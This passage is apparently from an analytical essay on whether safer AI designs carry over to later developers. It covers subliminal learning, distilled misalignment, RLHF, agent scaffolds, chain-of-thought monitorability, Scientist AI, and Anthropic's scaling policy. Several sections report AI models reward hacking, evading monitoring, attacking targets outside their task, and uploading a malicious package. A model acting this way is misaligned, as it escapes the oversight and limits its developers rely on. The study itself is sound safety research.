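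A careful company that sells access to a strong model may unintentionally help its competitors. They choose which of the model's answers to collect, and they have most reason to collect the ones that make their own models more capable. This complicates the argument that early work gives later developers a safer design to build on.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Students can also pick up traits that nobody asked the teacher about. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original design and repeats part of it. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as owls, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything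 but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found the same with undesirable behaviour, and with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers. They attribute this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then tends to move its parameters in the same direction as the teacher's, which changes the student's behaviour on other subjects too.

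In the reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues used 10,000 filtered outputs for each trait. Some effects were large. For example, one Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. A Gemma model showed a weaker effect, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost none.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used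 in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before any training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect after training all the parameters of a much smaller model. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting parameters and training data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A company that trains on a rival's outputs is closer to the second case.

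*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether misalignment passes from one model to another. The researchers trained a Llama model to give bad advice on a narrow subject until 83.3% of its test answers were misaligned, meaning unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful but still coherent. They then used it as the teacher for fresh copies of the original model, which gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before this training. The training prompts were harmless, and when students learned from the teacher's own answers, the researchers first removed any that were misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers still rose to 57.6% in students that copied the teacher's answers and 71.5% in students that matched its probabilities. It was 67.2% when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored them. When the training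 material was maths problems, the rate was lower, between about 24% and 32%.

Askin and colleagues then tried the reverse, using an aligned teacher with misaligned students, again without any material specifically about safety. The students returned almost to the level of the original model. Good behaviour had passed on more completely than bad behaviour, which is the best evidence so far against the expected asymmetry. Askin and colleagues think this may be because the models had extensive safety training before the experiment, so the aligned teacher was restoring what they had once learned. The method may not work as well on a model that never had such training, or on one unrelated to the teacher.

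Capability can also pass between models through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes student models that gained skills this way, and others that gained a tendency to cheat at a computer game. The paper doesn't establish how much this matters in the training companies actually do.

### Text about earlier AI systems

Language models also learn how an AI system is expected to behave, because the internet is full of stories, news and research papers about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving well for one model and badly for the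 other. Each model, in the role of an AI assistant, then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to avoid being shut down.

| Training text | Bad action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

These figures are for scenarios resembling those in the invented documents. On a separate set without matching documents, the good examples still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference.

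All four models then had the same further training, including standard safety training. The model given good examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

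A model can pick up behaviour from human characters too. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 stories in which helpful characters mentioned bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters mentioned crows. In ordinary chats afterwards, the AI assistant took up the habit of the helpful characters, whom it resembled more. One possible explanation, from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer during pretraining, and later training puts the assistant together from pieces of them. The assistant may then have values its developers never chose.

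Early AI systems can influence later ones even if nobody copies their design, because people write about how today's chatbots behave and developers train the next models on that writing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) predicts that, if progress stays gradual, evidence about current systems will shape what their successors learn to expect of themselves more than speculation about superintelligence will. If so, a well-behaved early system would do some good just by being widely discussed. But experts also write a lot about how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and later models are trained on that too.

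The results in *Alignment Pretraining* nevertheless weaken the case for building the early system, because the documents that worked so well were fiction. If a developer can get most of the benefit from a few billion words of invented examples, it doesn't need a safe and capable predecessor to supply real ones.

### A safety method that everyone adopted

Published methods are the easiest thing to inherit, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread further than any other method from safety research. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

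P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually penalise large departures from its original behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

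Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 because he wanted a basic way to train AI on goals that are hard to write down. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. OpenAI's safety researchers applied RLHF to language models by 2019, and the company later used it in products.

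Other companies had an obvious reason to copy reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The gain in safety was more modest, with the new models producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Meta used RLHF on Llama 2 the following year, and the safety stage of DeepSeek's R1 training uses a closely related method.

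These companies inherited RLHF, a way to train a model towards whatever scores well. Each company decides what its raters should reward, so a careful developer's standards don't come with the method. RLHF also rewards answers that look good to people, and Christiano accepts that some of those answers may be bad in ways people miss.

RLHF spread because it was useful, which also led critics to accuse its inventors of speeding up the field. A commenter under Christiano's post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The commenter also blamed it for setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and thought it had brought advanced AI roughly eight to sixteen weeks closer.

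Christiano disagreed. He thought that training on good examples of conversation would have worked nearly as well, and that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users and made it much easier to try, at a time when people hadn't noticed how far language models had already come. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI development by one to four weeks, and his "wild" guess for his own work on RLHF and early language models was a few days. He also argued that most of the time gained by avoiding RLHF would have been lost later, as developers caught up. If safety researchers at OpenAI had done harm, he thought it was more by helping to train large language models than by inventing RLHF.

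The commenter's best evidence came soon afterwards, in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that insulted and threatened some users. Outside observers guessed that it had been trained without RLHF, and the commenter took this to show that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, and that training on highly rated examples could have produced something much better.

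The two sides differ by weeks, which is small beside the years that the LessWrong reader attributed to Yudkowsky. But everyone adopted RLHF because it made their products better, so it is difficult to claim both that its wide adoption mattered a great deal to safety and that it hardly affected the pace of AI. The most consistent defence is Christiano's point that others would have invented it soon, which reduces both the harm he did and the credit he deserves.

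Later safety methods are spreading too. OpenAI published one called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), outside researchers applied it to open models, using other reasoning models as teachers. How safe the student models became depended on the teacher, and larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. Students of smaller teachers also tended to lose more of their general ability.

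### When later developers keep safety

Safety fixes that take few resources are the most likely to last. *SafeGene* presents a reusable add-on that developers can apply after fine-tuning. It lowered the average attack success rate from 39.91% to 28.44%, below its level before fine-tuning, while accuracy on the developers' own tasks stayed at about 90%. Adding good examples to pretraining also takes fairly few resources. Building a whole model like SafeLM takes a lot, but one such model could serve as a teacher for many others.

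These experiments show what later developers could do, but there is less evidence about what they choose to do. Some of it is encouraging. *DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on risks such as deception. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from Moonshot, one of the companies accused of distilling American models, scored 74.93% for safety, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 73.14%. The scores don't show whether distillation contributed to Kimi's safety. Only about 13 points separated the best and worst models, and none was best in every category.

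Some developers of open models now check for losses of safety themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results on 88 sets of safety tasks for a family of six open models, the developer's previous model and two competitors' models. It also covers tests of the new models as agents in 311 tasks, some containing malicious instructions. A developer that runs such tests on every release will at least know when a new model is less safe than the last.

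The early-design argument requires later systems to inherit much of the safer design's advantage, though not all of it. With the numbers from the earlier invented example, careful capabilities work that shortens preparation by one month is worthwhile only if later systems keep more than two-thirds of that advantage. None of these experiments measures that share directly, since a model that refuses harmful requests in a test may still be dangerous in other ways.

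When safety measures are expensive and not useful to developers, someone has to require them. The maker of an open-weight model can try to do so through its licence, for example by forbidding certain uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models in the same family resemble one another, but as developers modify each other's models, the licences tend to become more permissive and the documentation gets shorter.

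## Whether a safer design can be recognised in advance

Even if later developers keep an early design and its safety, careful people still have to promote the right one. Promoting a design has the most effect while several approaches are competing, when nobody has yet seen any of them work at a dangerous level of ability.

In the earlier invented example, careful people would have to pick the safer of two designs at least five times in six to make up for one lost month of preparation. Careful capabilities work there lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.0075, and each lost month added 0.005. Suppose they pick the safer design with probability p, and that promoting the wrong one raises the risk by as much as promoting the right one lowers it. The expected reduction is then 0.0075 × (2p − 1). If they are right three times in four, it is 0.00375, less than one lost month adds.

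Language model agents are the best test so far of whether people can recognise a safer design in advance, because people argued in 2023 that these agents were safer and gave reasons specific enough to check.

### Why language model agents looked safer

A language model agent works on a task by calling a language model repeatedly. The program around the model, called a scaffold, sets the prompt for each call and determines how the output is used. AutoGPT, a popular early example, prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a user's goal, carried out the step with tools such as a web browser, and then prompted it again.

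In the summer of 2023 Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, called such agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He was comparing them with larger models trained end to end, which means adjusting a whole system until its results score well, regardless of how it produces them.

An agent like AutoGPT takes steps that a person can understand and would rate highly as a way to reach the goal. Its developer doesn't have to turn the goal into a measurable score, so the agent has no score to raise by cheating (known as reward hacking). Christiano thought agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

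A good scaffold also lets a weaker model do the work of a stronger one. This mattered to Christiano because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. He thought the danger grew with the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end, so a simpler model in a better scaffold would be safer than an equally capable complex model. People also design the divisions between an agent's steps, so they can inspect its work and intervene at those points.

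All of this compares systems of equal ability. Better agents also attract investment in AI. Christiano tentatively guessed that speeding them up would do good overall, but he was unsure, even after allowing for time he expected the field to get back later. He said he would "strongly discourage anyone" from doing it as a way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers were going to look for the same improvements anyway. In terms of the earlier formula, he thought the gap in risk between the designs (Ru − Rs) was large, but that a safety-minded person could do little to change which one won (Δq). He was defending the publication of information about what agents can do, and citing him in support of the early-design argument would misrepresent his conclusion.

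### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate

Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, went further in an entry for a 2023 essay contest. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were language model agents. Each had a written backstory and a record of its observations in English. The scaffold used GPT-3.5 to identify important memories, draw general conclusions from them, and plan the resident's next day. One resident started the day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

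Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that goals written in English avoid two common failures of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. The researchers could have asked a language agent to stack the bricks. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and kept collecting them when chests were scarce. A language agent would take into account that spare keys are useless. People can also read a language agent's plans, and a weaker AI system could check them automatically.

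They concluded that language agents should lower the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, in which people lose control of AGI, by about one order of magnitude. Their starting point was a set of estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The more cautious of their two numerical examples halves two of his figures and takes a quarter off another:

| Condition, given that someone builds AGI | Carlsmith | With language agents |
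|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI of similar ability | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall risk (the product) | 0.099 | 0.019 |

The bolder example divides the first and third figures by ten and the second by two, which lowers the risk to about 0.05%. That is a 200-fold reduction, compared with fivefold in the other example, and the claimed tenfold reduction falls between them.

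All three cuts depend on the agent's written goals and plans really governing what it does, although the multiplication treats them as separate gains. In the cautious example, the risk is 1.9% if they do and stays at 9.9% if they don't. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect a risk of 5.9%, about two-fifths lower than 9.9%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also meant their figures to allow for the possibility that developers build something other than language agents, which requires a lot of confidence that they won't. If other designs carry the risk Carlsmith estimated, even perfectly safe language agents would bring the total risk down to 1.9% only if there is at least an 81% chance that AGI takes this form. Their bolder example requires at least a 99.5% chance.

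Another of their assumptions has become less plausible. They thought the model inside an agent would find it hard to pursue aims of its own, partly because nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent's actions. That was a fair description of Smallville, but developers now train models to work as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its new flagship model, gives examples of the model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

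Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, unlike Christiano, recommended directing capabilities work towards language agents. They thought avoiding agents altogether might be safer still, but that any investment in agents should go to language agents.

### The objections in 2023

One critic of Christiano's post thought it described a kind of agent that nobody was likely to build. The critic thought AutoGPT didn't really work, and knew of no natural task on which dividing the work among separate calls beat a well-written prompt. The critic believed the fastest way to improve agents would be to train them end to end in complicated environments, and that this was among the worst ways AI could develop for anyone trying to align it. The critic also expected written reasoning to become less faithful as models learned to do the same work internally.

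Christiano replied that models already did much better when they could write out their thoughts, and that they had learned this by copying people. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's instant answers, its reasoned answers and its answers with tools would widen. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably a smaller one than RLHF made. Another reader supported him by citing Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had shown that several parts of its scaffold improved its play. The critic accepted the example but suspected that OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning, and need much less scaffolding, if it wanted to solve such a problem.

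Christiano then revised the post to clarify that he was defending better scaffolds and an understanding of agents, not end-to-end training. That made his claim easier to defend, but the label "language model agent" no longer identified the safe design, because a developer could build a language model agent either way.

Someone else asked what these agents were supposed to displace. The only alternative anyone mentioned was the older kind of reinforcement learning agent, which looked much harder to build. If every developer will build language model agents anyway, extra work on them brings powerful AI sooner without changing its design. One reply, on Christiano's view, is that developers could still choose how much of an agent's ability came from its scaffold and how much from a larger model. But the objection remains strong against anyone who promotes agents in general.

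### How developers train agents now

The critic turned out to be right about training. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that the company got its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow. The results persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up this kind of training. At about the time Christiano was guessing that end-to-end training would matter little, OpenAI had private evidence that it would matter a lot. An outsider trying to pick the safer design that summer lacked the most important fact about how developers would build it.

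The size of the effect became public later, when DeepSeek published its results in January 2025. OpenAI also trains Astra in this general way. OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, instead of following steps that a person laid out.

Scaffolds still matter, but it is harder to say how much. METR grew out of the evaluation team whose work Christiano was defending. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their models. One of METR's, called ReAct, just lets the model act, see the result and act again. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with the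 companies' specialised scaffolds than with METR's.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger effects in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on many tests. They wrote that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is running as which model. That doesn't restore the 2023 safety case, because a scaffold can raise scores by giving a model better tools or more attempts while leaving the planning to a network that developers trained end to end.

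### Whether the reasoning stayed readable

End-to-end training did not make agents opaque at once. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of notes in ordinary language, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why people can often learn something from these notes. In an ordinary transformer, information passes from lower layers to higher ones as the model produces each word, and a result from a high layer can get back to the lower layers only as written text. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually follow it because the model learned to write from human text. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could do silently, but they might stop.

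Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pointed out that when models planned to cheat, their reasoning often contained explicit phrases such as "Let's hack". This was useful to developers, but it also showed that reward hacking had appeared earlier than Christiano had suggested it might. They warned that the reasoning might not stay informative. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in clear English. Training for shorter reasoning can remove important steps, and a new architecture might let models reason without words.

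Soon afterwards, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI grader to score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and for coverage (whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer). The grader scored five models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on difficult questions they had answered correctly. Legibility ranged from 97% to 99.9% of the maximum score, and coverage from 95% to 99%. The scores don't establish faithfulness, since a model may not have reached its answer through the clear and complete argument it gives. But they show that two years after the dispute, the critic's forecast had not come true in any obvious way.

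Developers had some control over this. OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to make it look good. Developers can easily break such a policy by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least its second such mistake.

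Astra, released in September 2026, was a clear step backwards. OpenAI reported that its reasoning was shorter and less informative than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly so. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, researchers changed something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. This loss of faithfulness would be hard to notice by reading the text alone. Astra could also sometimes evade monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Britain's AI minister as saying that government testers found the raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret".

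Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. The British testers' results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. In later comments on Christiano's post, one reader maintained that transformers could barely combine two facts reliably without writing anything down, while another thought they could already answer most questions immediately and needed visible reasoning only for the hardest. Astra's results favour the second view. They also weaken the argument that dangerous plans must show up in the text, because a model can now carry out harder tasks without writing anything.

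Pachocki thinks OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning. All three changes come from making models more useful, so other developers will likely face them too.

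Astra's architecture caused a separate worry because some of the reasoning that might have appeared in words stays inside the network. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explained that part of the model is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees that the hidden reasoning is probably limited, but describes the design as a step towards more opaque systems.

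Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about its successors at other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Their concern is the early-design argument applied to a less readable design. If a leading developer shows that looping works, competitors have a strong commercial reason to extend it and much less reason to copy OpenAI's limits.

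The loss may be partly reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to make their reasoning more informative about what they do next. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. For an output o that followed reasoning z, the reward is

r = (1/length of o) × [log P(o given z) − log(average P(o) over all the chains of thought)]

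Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes first, the reward is zero, because a reader can't use the reasoning to predict what the model will do. The training also penalises changes in what the model does after given reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

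Anwar and colleagues trained an open-weight OpenAI model to reason more briefly, which lowered its average score for legibility and coverage on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. A developer could therefore keep its model's reasoning more readable if it accepted slower and more expensive output, but competitors would not have to do the same.

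A model whose reasoning is harder to read can still behave better. OpenAI simulated about 54,000 coding tasks and flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning more often showed awareness that it might be in a test, but the reduction was similar when OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning did so. Anyone who decided in 2023 that the safer design was the one with readable reasoning would now have to choose between a model that is easier to inspect and one that seems to misbehave less.

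### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Investigators would have had much less evidence if an equally capable system had produced no written reasoning.

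Another incident shows why a readable statement may not be reliable. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anyone reading the reasoning could see what the model was doing and its excuse, but that did not prevent the upload.

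The UK AI Security Institute tested something closer to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that people can constrain an agent by telling it what not to do. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. That is a large effect for one sentence of English. But in a set of runs chosen because such behaviour was more likely, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often went past them. It may also have realised that the targets were simulated, so the test doesn't establish how often it would do the same in the real world.

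Christiano's comparison has held up better than his forecast. An agent that works through readable steps and relies on a weaker model may well be safer than an equally capable one trained end to end, and nothing since 2023 refutes that. But developers built a different kind of agent, for reasons that had little to do with safety. The critic predicted this from the way companies pursue performance. To recognise a safer design in advance, people have to predict how competitors will train it as well as how it works in its original form.

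### Scientist AI

Other researchers have tried to build safety into a design from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, so named because it is meant to explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could account for the available data. Another answers questions by working out what each theory implies and weighting the answers by how plausible the theories are. Training does not reward the system for bringing about a result, so it should give the system no reason to seek power or mislead its users.

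Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues worked out how cautious such an estimate needs to be. Suppose a guardrail assigns 90% probability to a theory that gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to one that gives it a 40% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 4.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious rule instead uses the theory with the highest product of probability and harm. The products are 0.0009 and 0.04, so the rule uses the second theory's 40% estimate and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues proved that,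 with enough independent data, the rule's estimate will not be lower than the true risk, provided the true theory is among the candidates.

Versions of this guardrail have been tested in a small simulated game in which some of an agent's choices could cause an explosion. A real guardrail would have to search a vast number of theories quickly, and someone would have to define harm for it. It would also need to avoid blocking so many harmless actions that people turned it off. A system that only answers questions can still become the planning part of an agent if a user keeps asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carries out the answers.

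In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, with about $30 million to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper set out a research plan but did not present a working system that could compete with a frontier model. The leading companies have instead built their strongest models to work as agents. Developers would find it easier to adopt Scientist AI as a guardrail, because they could add it to an agent they already have. If they did, the safer design would spread without having to outcompete other designs.

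### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI programme relies more on mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, describes its three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that world model. Ideally the verifier produces a proof that anyone can check, but the programme also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

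An AI system that controls batteries on Britain's electricity grid is one example. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model would contain equations for how supply, demand and the batteries affect the frequency, with limits on how fast each can change. The verifier would try to prove that the controller's commands keep the frequency within range under every condition the equations allow. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. If the proof failed, a simpler backup controller would take over.

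Computer scientists have used the same kind of proof on ordinary software for decades. CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, and its developers proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the code. Yang and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They found errors in the central stages of every other compiler they tested, while the only errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

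An AI system that deals with people and physical objects is much harder to prove safe. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a mathematical model gives no strong guarantee about the physical world unless the model is accurate, and that nobody has, for example, a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Better AI helps more with writing proofs than with making the models accurate. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked proofs of olympiad problems in 2024, but writing a proof doesn't test whether the equations it starts from leave out something that matters.

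The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop the approach for uses such as energy networks. The approach is closest to practical use in settings like these, where engineers already have good equations and agreed limits, which they lack for a general assistant that writes software and sends emails. Developers elsewhere have taken up proof-writing tools more readily than the whole design, partly because correct proofs are useful even to developers who don't accept the safety argument.

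## What happens when one careful developer holds back

The early-design argument assumes that when a careful developer stops, a less careful one takes over. The clearest official statement of this assumption is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

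The claim assumes that other developers will reach the level of the one that stopped, that they will do so soon, and that they will be less careful when they get there. Each of these assumptions could be wrong independently of the others.

### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the protections each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that eleven others have since adopted similar ones.

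The promise always had an exception. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its own protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It moved stronger protections, including security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model's parameters, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.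 Anthropic has to acknowledge in these reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

In two cases, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither case covers a close race in which some competitors have weak protections, the situation people worry about most.

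Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If the company had left the promise in place and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, whether or not they did. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about this than to retain a promise nobody would follow.

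They still worried about what was lost in the change. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps government action, and keeping it would have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model won't have the same effect. Many people had also understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken them without publishing anything in return.

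I think the change in the default is the most important part, and it is easy to miss because both versions allowed Anthropic to respond to its competitors.

 

Anthropic's old policy was to start with strong protections, which it could lower if others didn't keep up. Its new policy is to start with weaker protections and raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Every other developer could reason the same way. If three companies each wait for the other two to adopt expensive protections, none of them will, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic's answer is for outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's case for safety. Williams and Freund replied that, by this logic, the company should have pushed harder for regulation.

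Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the passage about the weakest protections. The wording implies that the least careful developer is also the fastest. If a leader pauses, the fastest developer still working sets the pace, whether or not it has the weakest protections.

### How close the competitors are

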